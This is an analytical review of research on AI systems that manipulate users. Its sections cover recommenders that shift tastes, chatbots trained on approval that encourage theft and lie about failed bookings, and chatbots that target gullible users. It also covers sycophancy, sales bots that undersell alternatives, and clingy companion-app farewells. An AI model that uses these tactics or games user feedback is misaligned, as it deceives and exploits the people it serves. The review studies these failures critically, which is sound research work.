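Rules against deception don't protect a customer who believes nothing false. The airline customer knew that she could choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Suppose that the voucher would arrive today and the refund in a week. An assistant with a sales target could truthfully tell her this and remind her several times that she had said she was short of money. If she took the voucher, she would be $270 worse off without having been deceived. The airline would have used her hardship to sell her the worse option, and a rule against doing that could be as precise as a rule against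 hidden fees.

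## Whether optimisation produces manipulation that nobody intended

In the airline experiment, the assistant used the customer's money troubles against her only after the researchers had told it to promote the voucher. An airline could train an assistant on sales figures alone and get the same behaviour without anyone having asked for it. Definitions of manipulation that require intent, such as Noggle's, exclude such cases, and how much that matters depends on how often they occur.

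### Serving the user or changing her

A system trained to raise engagement can learn what a user likes and supply it, or it can shift her tastes towards content that holds her attention for longer. Shifting her tastes usually lowers engagement at first, so it improves the system's score only if that score includes later engagement.

At each step, the system's score depends on the user's current preferences and the action the system takes. Her preferences at the next step depend on the same two things. A one-step optimiser picks the action with the highest score at the current step and ignores its effect on her later preferences. A many-step optimiser picks the series of actions with the highest total score, so its choice takes into account how each action affects her later preferences.

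Suppose a video app shows Maria one video a day. She likes cooking and watches 10 minutes of any cooking video. She has little interest in conspiracy theories and would watch 6 minutes of her first video about them. But each one would make her more interested, so she would watch 12 minutes of the second and 15 of the third.

| What the app shows | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
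| Cooking every day | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Conspiracy theories every day | 6 | 12 | 15 | 33 |

An optimiser that considers only the current day shows Maria cooking videos, which yield 10 minutes, rather than conspiracy theories, which yield 6. Cooking doesn't change her tastes, so the optimiser makes the same choice on the next two days. An optimiser that looks two days ahead also chooses cooking, because it totals 20 minutes and conspiracy theories total 18. One that looks three days ahead chooses conspiracy theories on all three days, because they total more than the 30 minutes from cooking, and no mixture of the two totals more than 28.

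Trial and error on enough users would find the better sequence, even if nobody at the company wanted Maria to believe in conspiracies and the software had no understanding of what a belief is. But the same figures could come from a language course with a dull first lesson and an enjoyable third, and Maria might be very glad that the app had persisted with it. The mechanism explains how software can come to change people without anyone planning it, but not whether the change wrongs them.

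### Recommenders in simulation

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this mechanism on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items closer to that direction. They used a model from economics to simulate how users drift towards tastes that the recommender makes convenient to hold. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes there.

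The researchers trained one recommender on engagement at the next step and another on engagement over many steps. They then valued users' choices in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
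|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many-step | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Many-step with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The many-step recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the one-step version, but its users came to choose things they would earlier have found worthless. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction less strongly, so limiting how far ahead a system plans reduced the problem but did not remove it.

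The last row shows an attempt to remedy this by including the other two valuations in the objective. It worked well for the simulated users. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it was almost 30 per cent, and the penalised recommender got less engagement than the one-step one. A company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily.

Carroll and colleagues chose the conditions so that manipulation would be advantageous, and they acknowledged that real settings may differ. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have.

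Recommenders trained on live feedback are now in use. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one for videos. In A/B tests, it increased time spent in the app by about 0.3 per cent and watch time by about 0.6 per cent. The report treats users' feedback as a direct reflection of their real preferences. In a sense that would be true of Maria's feedback too, since by day three she really does want to watch 15 minutes about conspiracies, but we can't tell from her watch time whether she already had that preference or the app created it.

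### Chatbots trained on approval

The best-known experiment on chatbots comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, talk to simulated users in four settings. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers took the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad ones, adjusted the chatbot accordingly, and repeated the process.

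| Setting | What the user brings | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Encouragement, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which fails because of an error the user can't see | False claims that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice | Doubt about whether to try something risky | Replies that left out the dangers |
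| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinions | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew worse. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory closely so nobody would notice.

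These conversations lasted only one or two turns, which left little time to change anyone's tastes the way the video app changed Maria's. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming", which means exploiting faults in how people already give feedback, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the person. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence about what better methods would do. The chatbot results arise because people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them, and a system trained on approval will produce more of those replies even if it doesn't look ahead.

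### A susceptible minority

Most people wouldn't approve of a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom would reward bad advice. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, and the profiles of the susceptible ones implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' harmful plans while giving the others proper advice, because treating the two groups differently earned the highest score. A company checking a sample of conversations could easily miss this, since a sample of fifty would include, on average, only one with a susceptible user.

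The chatbot in effect learned to profile its users, though nobody had built a profiling system or told it who was gullible. In a version with equal numbers of gullible and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and training still produced targeting, slightly faster than before. In another version, all users opened with the same message, so any differences had to emerge in conversation. The chatbot then behaved harmfully with 75 per cent of the gullible users and 20 per cent of the rest.

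### Fixes that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data.

They then used another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting it mostly replaced one problem with another. The chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who gives up the trip never learns that the booking tool failed.

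The harmful chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy). Adding the safety examples even improved some scores, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy and was about as harmful as before. A company that relied on those tests would have become more confident in the product without good reason.

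The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times the size of the original. But every user was simulated, and the researchers had written the susceptible ones to reward bad behaviour. They accept that some of the settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, but argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real people give feedback like this.

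### Whether real people reward bad advice

There is now some evidence that users favour conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate data from users who had rated Claude's replies, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more thumbs-up than average.

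Williams and colleagues had to simulate this kind of feedback. The real feedback doesn't prove that training on it made Claude worse, and Sharma and colleagues note that people may just like to defer to someone else. They also found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, well below the 2 per cent in the simulation. The simulated effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group shrank, but nobody has shown that it would persist at one in 300.

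Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji and used its predictions as part of the reward for Meta's assistant. They compared three versions that differed only in how much weight the predictions had, each on at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight received 28 per cent more hearts, though this was only a rise from about 1 heart per 1,000 replies to 1.28. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

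The chatbot also began saying goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so farewells had attracted more hearts in the training data. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn. Nobody at Meta intended this. Needless farewells are silly rather than manipulative, but the experiment confirms on real users that training a chatbot on approval can teach it tricks for winning approval. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially easy to exploit.

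Meta has gone further by optimising the characters that people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger directly for engagement, as *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, but Meta also used a model that predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes to help choose training examples. Seven of the eight versions it released over nine months raised engagement, and the best raised the depth of engagement by 19.4 per cent. Each test lasted seven days, long enough to show that people used the characters more but too short to show much about lasting changes in what they wanted.

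### Sales pitches that drift from the truth

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the kind of training a retailer might use. El and Zou had two small open models write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, then trained them on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. They instructed the models to stay truthful, but one of the trained models described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

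The method that raised the share of misleading pitches most took it from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent for the Qwen model and from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent for the Llama model. The paper reports these as increases of 57 and 14 per cent, which is correct but makes changes of about half a percentage point or less sound dramatic. Even so, a retailer that sent out a million pitches would send several thousand more misleading ones. The researchers also tested one of the Llama versions with real people, who preferred its pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

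Of the two models, Qwen had the larger increase in misleading pitches, yet it hardly sold more than before, so the results aren't evidence that lying sold the products. In a separate test with social media posts, training on approval made Llama's posts more popular and reduced the share containing disinformation from 7.78 per cent to as little as 5.53. Training for sales or popularity can therefore make a model less honest, but it doesn't always do so.

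Results from one setting may also be a poor guide to results in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments. The models that manipulated most in one environment were hardly more likely than the others to do so in another. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order every time. A retailer therefore can't assume that a chatbot that behaved well in a negotiation test will behave well in customer service.

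### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case outside the laboratory happened in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. (This was separate from the later withdrawal of the whole model.)

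OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also thought users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also seemed to add to the sycophancy in some cases.

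OpenAI's decision to release the update resembles the grocery firm's choice of message. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update on the strength of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

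Nobody seems to have wanted this result, since OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. The episode is therefore good evidence that ordinary product development can produce objectionable influence by accident. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and was judging its own work. We can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

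It also provides little support for the many-step mechanism. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, says this is normal, because developers mostly train chatbots on ratings from single sessions. Judging a chatbot over months could discourage empty flattery if the measure were whether users still thought its advice had been good, but measuring whether they kept coming back would give the chatbot the same incentive as Maria's video app.

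### A side effect or a strategy

Flattery might simply be a habit that training strengthens. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models, from those that had only learned to predict text to finished assistants. Even the earliest versions shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. The shift in these early versions can't be a strategy for winning approval, because nobody had yet trained them on approval.

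The habit of giving in to objections had a different origin. When a user said, without giving a reason, that an answer seemed wrong, the earliest versions mostly stuck to the answer, while every version given further training gave in more often. Some of these later versions had only learned to imitate example answers, so even this habit doesn't require a reward for pleasing people.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highly rated answers that a model already tends to give. The model does not need to plan for this to happen.

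The booking chatbot's behaviour is harder to explain as a habit, because when the judge removed conversations with lies about bookings, training produced another way to avoid an unhappy customer. Adapting like this is one of the signs of intent that Carroll and colleagues proposed in their later work on manipulation. Williams and colleagues also found that the reasoning their therapy chatbots wrote before replying nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive her for her own benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, so this is weaker evidence of intent than the change in behaviour.

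A customer who follows bad advice is just as badly off whether the system flatters out of habit or adapts its tactics. The difference matters more to the company, because it can train away a habit, but a system that adapts may switch to another tactic when one is blocked.

### What would settle the question

A company could settle much of this with a longer version of Meta's experiment with hearts. It would train two versions of a chatbot or recommender that differed only in whether users' reactions counted towards the reward, and assign users to them at random for several months. It would then give everyone the same version and see whether the two groups still wanted different things. A lasting difference would show that the system had changed what its users wanted. The company would also need to ask users whether they were glad of the change, because products that benefit people, such as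 a good language course, can change them lastingly too.

Two further results would point to manipulation. One would be bad advice concentrated among the users who reward it, as in the therapy experiment. The other would be a new tactic that users later regretted, appearing after the company stopped rewarding an old one, such as flattery, and retrained the system. Habit would be a poor explanation for that replacement. But if months of training on users' reactions produced no lasting difference, no targeting and no more regret than the other version, that would be good evidence that the simulations exaggerate the danger.

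Williams and colleagues avoided real users partly for ethical reasons, and nobody should train a chatbot to encourage addicts in order to see what happens. Companies that already train on users' reactions could make most of these measurements without exposing anyone to a new risk. If a company then found that its chatbot was targeting susceptible people and kept it in use, it could no longer call the result unintended.

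## How strongly AI can move consumers, and how manipulation is measured

A chatbot that has learned to target susceptible people may still fail to change what they do. Researchers therefore measure both propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or choices change after they interact with it. Propensity matters most to someone who defines manipulation by how an influence works, while someone concerned with harm also needs to know the efficacy and whether the people who changed their minds ended up worse off.

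### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their definition of harmful manipulation follows El-Sayed and colleagues' but adds that the manipulator must deliberately bypass or weaken a person's capacity to reason. The word "deliberately" makes little difference in practice, because the researchers counted tactics in the model's replies without trying to establish its intent.

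The researchers recruited 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each person did one of three tasks, which were to form a view on a public policy, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two invented health supplements. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more.

About a third of the participants learned more by talking to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. For another third, Gemini also had a hidden goal, but the researchers gave it no instruction to manipulate and told it not to deceive or invent information. The control group turned over cards with printed arguments instead of talking to an AI. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures the effect of the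 AI beyond that of one-sided reading material.

Participants then faced decisions they believed were real. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a small bonus to either support a cause, invest in their chosen fund or try their chosen supplement. The table gives the percentage of each group that did each thing. "Switched" covers people who started against the promoted side and crossed to it. "Firmed up" covers people who started neutral or in favour and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

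| Task | Outcome | Printed cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy | Firmed up | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy | Signed a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy | Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance | Switched | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance | Firmed up | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance | Invested the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
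| Health | Switched | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health | Firmed up | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The effects were largest in finance. The odds of switching funds (the number who switched divided by the number who didn't) were 3.4 times as high with the AI told to manipulate as with the cards, and 3.1 times as high with the AI that only had a goal. For policy, the figures were 2.1 and 1.8. Actions changed less than opinions. The odds of investing the bonus, for example, were at most 1.5 times as high.

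The AI made no detectable difference to whether participants paid for a supplement, the decision most like shopping. This is weak evidence that AI can't sell supplements, because the health cards took the form of customer reviews and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model repetitive and poorly informed on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics:

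- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against an out-group
- casting doubt on the user's sources
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was only given a goal. Yet no policy outcome differed significantly between the two groups.

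People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on their sources. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

Most of the AI's effect on policy views therefore seems to have come from something other than the eight tactics, such as ordinary argument or the ability to answer objections. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes honest persuasion. The difference between the last two columns is a better guide to what manipulation adds, and it is mostly small. But telling the model to manipulate raised switching between supplements from 41 to 55 per cent, so manipulative tactics may matter more where a model's ordinary arguments are weak.

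Results from India differed significantly from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests a chatbot on Americans learns little about how it will affect Indian customers.

### Replies to people who say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chatbot records, people said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations, which gives an app a clear signal that they are about to leave.

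The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the companion, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers coded every reply. They counted it as manipulative if it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, implied that the companion would suffer, pressed them for an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding them back. The two coders almost always agreed.

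The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31. The most common type of manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Many people say this to their friends, and a coder who treated it as politeness would have put the average for the five other apps nearer 25 per cent.

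The audit also can't show whether anyone designed these replies. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and a model could pick up clinginess from fiction or from training on users' approval.

To measure how well manipulative replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. After the plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four replies kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds.

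The paper describes this as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, which is fair for the number of messages, but people stayed only about 80 seconds longer. Their reasons for staying are more troubling than how long they stayed. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger for some of the extra messages people sent after manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that in 75 per cent of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the software. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long attachment.

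The participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have been in no hurry to leave. Someone who needs to sleep might leave sooner, or might find it harder to leave a companion she has talked to every night for a year.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how they would react. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 when the companion grabbed the user by the arm, 70 when it begged her not to leave, and 43 after "one more thing". People rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but it did not measurably worsen what they would tell others about the app or strengthen their view that the company deserved to be sued. Customers' complaints may therefore discourage a company from using possessive replies, but they would do little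 to discourage "one more thing", which held people longest and so would win an A/B test scored on engagement.

### Assistants with something to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured purchases, or something close to them. In its experiment, 2,012 American eBook readers chose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so the promoted books were on average no better or worse than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

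| What the shopper used | Chose a promoted book (%) | Accuracy in spotting promoted books (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with promoted books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot with promoted books first, described neutrally | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

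Random choice would have produced about 20 per cent. Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told it to persuade. The warning and labels had no statistically clear effect on what people chose. Hiding the persuasion reduced its effect by a third, but the hidden version still influenced far more people than the search page did. Very few of them could tell which books it had favoured.

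The chatbots succeeded mainly by underselling the books that weren't promoted. Adding caveats to those books and describing them flatly were the two behaviours most closely linked to people choosing a promoted book. The chatbots rarely made things up, so a regulator who looked only for false statements would have missed most of this behaviour. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers, which would make its approach closer to the neutral chatbot in the table, and the figures suggest that this separation matters a lot.

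It is less clear that the shoppers were worse off. Each could swap their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had used a persuading chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. The 5-point drop amounts to roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book, though the paper calls it modest.

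The same test gives reasons not to expect such large effects everywhere. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book, so most of them can't have cared much which one they got. People are presumably easier to steer when they have little at stake. Participants also had to choose a book, and changing which book a shopper picks is easier than making her buy one.

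*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) measures only propensity and involved no human buyers. It repeats an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged by the company deploying them, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The new study found that users could largely defeat the nudge with a short request for a table. The best such request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This defence is easy for users who suspect they need it, but in the eBook experiment only 22 per cent of those who used the openly persuading chatbot noticed any bias.

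*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) studied ordinary use by matching volunteers' browsing records to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it, 7.2 per cent searched for the brand within a week, up from 2.9 per cent in earlier weeks. The share who visited a retailer's page for the brand rose from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. Similar brands that the assistant hadn't named in the same answer gained much less. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which runs the panel of volunteers, and they don't report its size. They also observed no purchases, and some users may already have been leaning towards the brand when they asked. Even if the recommendations caused the whole increase, it shows the effect of ordinary advice, most of which was probably not manipulative.

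In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report seven randomised experiments that measured actual purchases on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a sale raised sales by 16.3 per cent compared with offering no live help. AI-assisted search and product descriptions raised them by 2 to 3 per cent, while using AI in advertising had no detectable effect. More people bought, but they didn't spend more per order.

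Returns and customer ratings didn't get worse, which suggests that the chatbot was mostly helping people, though many don't return a cheap item that disappoints them. Newer and less active customers responded most, either because they had more to learn or because they were easier to sway. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better information from that of persuasion. Two of them consulted for the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

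### Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

The best-known evidence that AI can persuade people comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a social or political question for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher when they faced GPT-4 with these details than when they faced a human without them.

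That comparison changes both the debater and the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details isolates the effect of the data. The original paper reported a significant difference, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew this in September because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the details raised the odds by 48.7 per cent. The margin of error runs from a 2.9 per cent fall to a 127.6 per cent rise, so the details may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

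In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three personalisation methods added more than a point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

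Once corrected, the two studies don't conflict, because Salvi and colleagues' margin of error is wide enough to include a small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is much more precise and should carry more weight. But it is an average, so personalisation could produce the same 0.43 points by moving 2 per cent of people by 21.5 points and nobody else. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot learned to single out a group of that size.

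Both studies concern debate or politics, so applying them to purchases is an inference. Someone may have held a view on immigration for twenty years but have no view on which blender to buy. Companies can also personalise which product they show and when, as well as the argument, and they may know that a customer is short of money that week.

The evidence closer to spending is mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, and appeals personalised to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that people chose AI-written advertisements matched to their personality about as often as human-written ones (51.1 per cent of the time). When the AI used general principles such as authority and scarcity instead, its share rose to 59.1 per cent. This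 suggests that AI is no better than people at matching advertisements to personality, but the study measured preferences rather than purchases, so it doesn't show whether matching increases sales. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites conversations about charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave.

On current evidence, fitting an argument to a person most likely makes it a little more persuasive on average. That agrees with El-Sayed and colleagues, who ranked personalisation as the least risky of their six mechanisms. But the average effect doesn't show how much a company gains by using personal data to find the few customers who are easiest to exploit.

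### Automated tests and their errors

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated tests of propensity. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour, gave them to 14 models and had three other models judge the replies. The judges found the behaviour in 48 per cent of conversations on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30 to 61 per cent.

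The most common kind, at 79 per cent, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the model to summarise or rephrase. Encouraging a sense of friendship to keep users followed at 77 per cent. Sycophancy was the least common, at 13 per cent. The other three were favouring the developer's own products, posing as a person and agreeing to produce harmful material.

The prompts were written to provoke manipulation, so the 48 per cent figure doesn't show how common it is in ordinary conversations. Some of the categories can also include behaviour that isn't manipulation. A model that writes disinformation at a user's request is doing harm, but it isn't manipulating that user, and a summary can change the meaning of a text through incompetence. The judges may have been biased too. Google's Gemini, one of the three judges, found less favouritism towards Google's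 products in Gemini models than the other two did. The test covers 14 models, all now old, takes one reply per prompt, and can't include companies' private instructions to their chatbots, where a sales target would be.

*DarkBench* also has no human participants, so it can't show whether the behaviour it measures changes what people do. A model's score is a poor guide to how many customers it would sway, because tactics and results were only loosely connected in the DeepMind experiments. Simulated users aren't a reliable substitute for people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the proportion of replies that were manipulative rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent for the Gemini model told to manipulate.

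More fundamentally, judges disagree about whether a message is manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues' automated judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time on difficult ones. This supports Klenk's doubt that the words alone can show whether a message is manipulative.

### Tools that expose tactics to users

The same difficulty limits tools meant to warn people during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues built and tested one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), published in October. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half had the tool, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tagged suspect replies from then on. Clicking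 on a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained how it might work on the user and what hidden goal it might serve.

People with the tool shifted 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal than people without it. The tool worked far better than the "Sponsored" labels in the eBook experiment, perhaps because it explains what the chatbot is doing, whereas a label identifies a product. But the study didn't include a group that got only the opening warning, so we can't tell how much the detailed explanations added. It also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so we don't know whether the tool would make people reject good advice too.

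The larger problem is that the tool read the chatbot's plan for each tactic, written before the reply, instead of detecting the tactic in the reply itself. A real company would not share its chatbot's plans. Smith and colleagues had tried using the text alone and given up. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a language model's labels scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against those of two human readers. The two readers, who both co-wrote the paper, scored only 0.35 to 0.49 against each other. The 78 per cent is therefore what might be achieved with a perfect detector, which does not yet exist.

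### An experiment with real purchases

No existing study combines a randomised sales goal, customers spending their own money and a later check on whether they were glad of what they bought. A large retailer could run one by randomly assigning customers to one of two shopping assistants, one built to help people find what suits them and the other to sell promoted products. Prices, stock and display order would be the same for both, and both would have to tell the truth. In each group, half the customers would get an assistant with access to their purchase history and half would get one with no information about them, which would show what personal data adds when money is involved.

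The sample would have to be large, because real effects are likely to be much smaller than in the eBook experiment. If 3 per cent of customers normally buy a promoted product, the retailer would need about 53,000 customers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 3.3 per cent.

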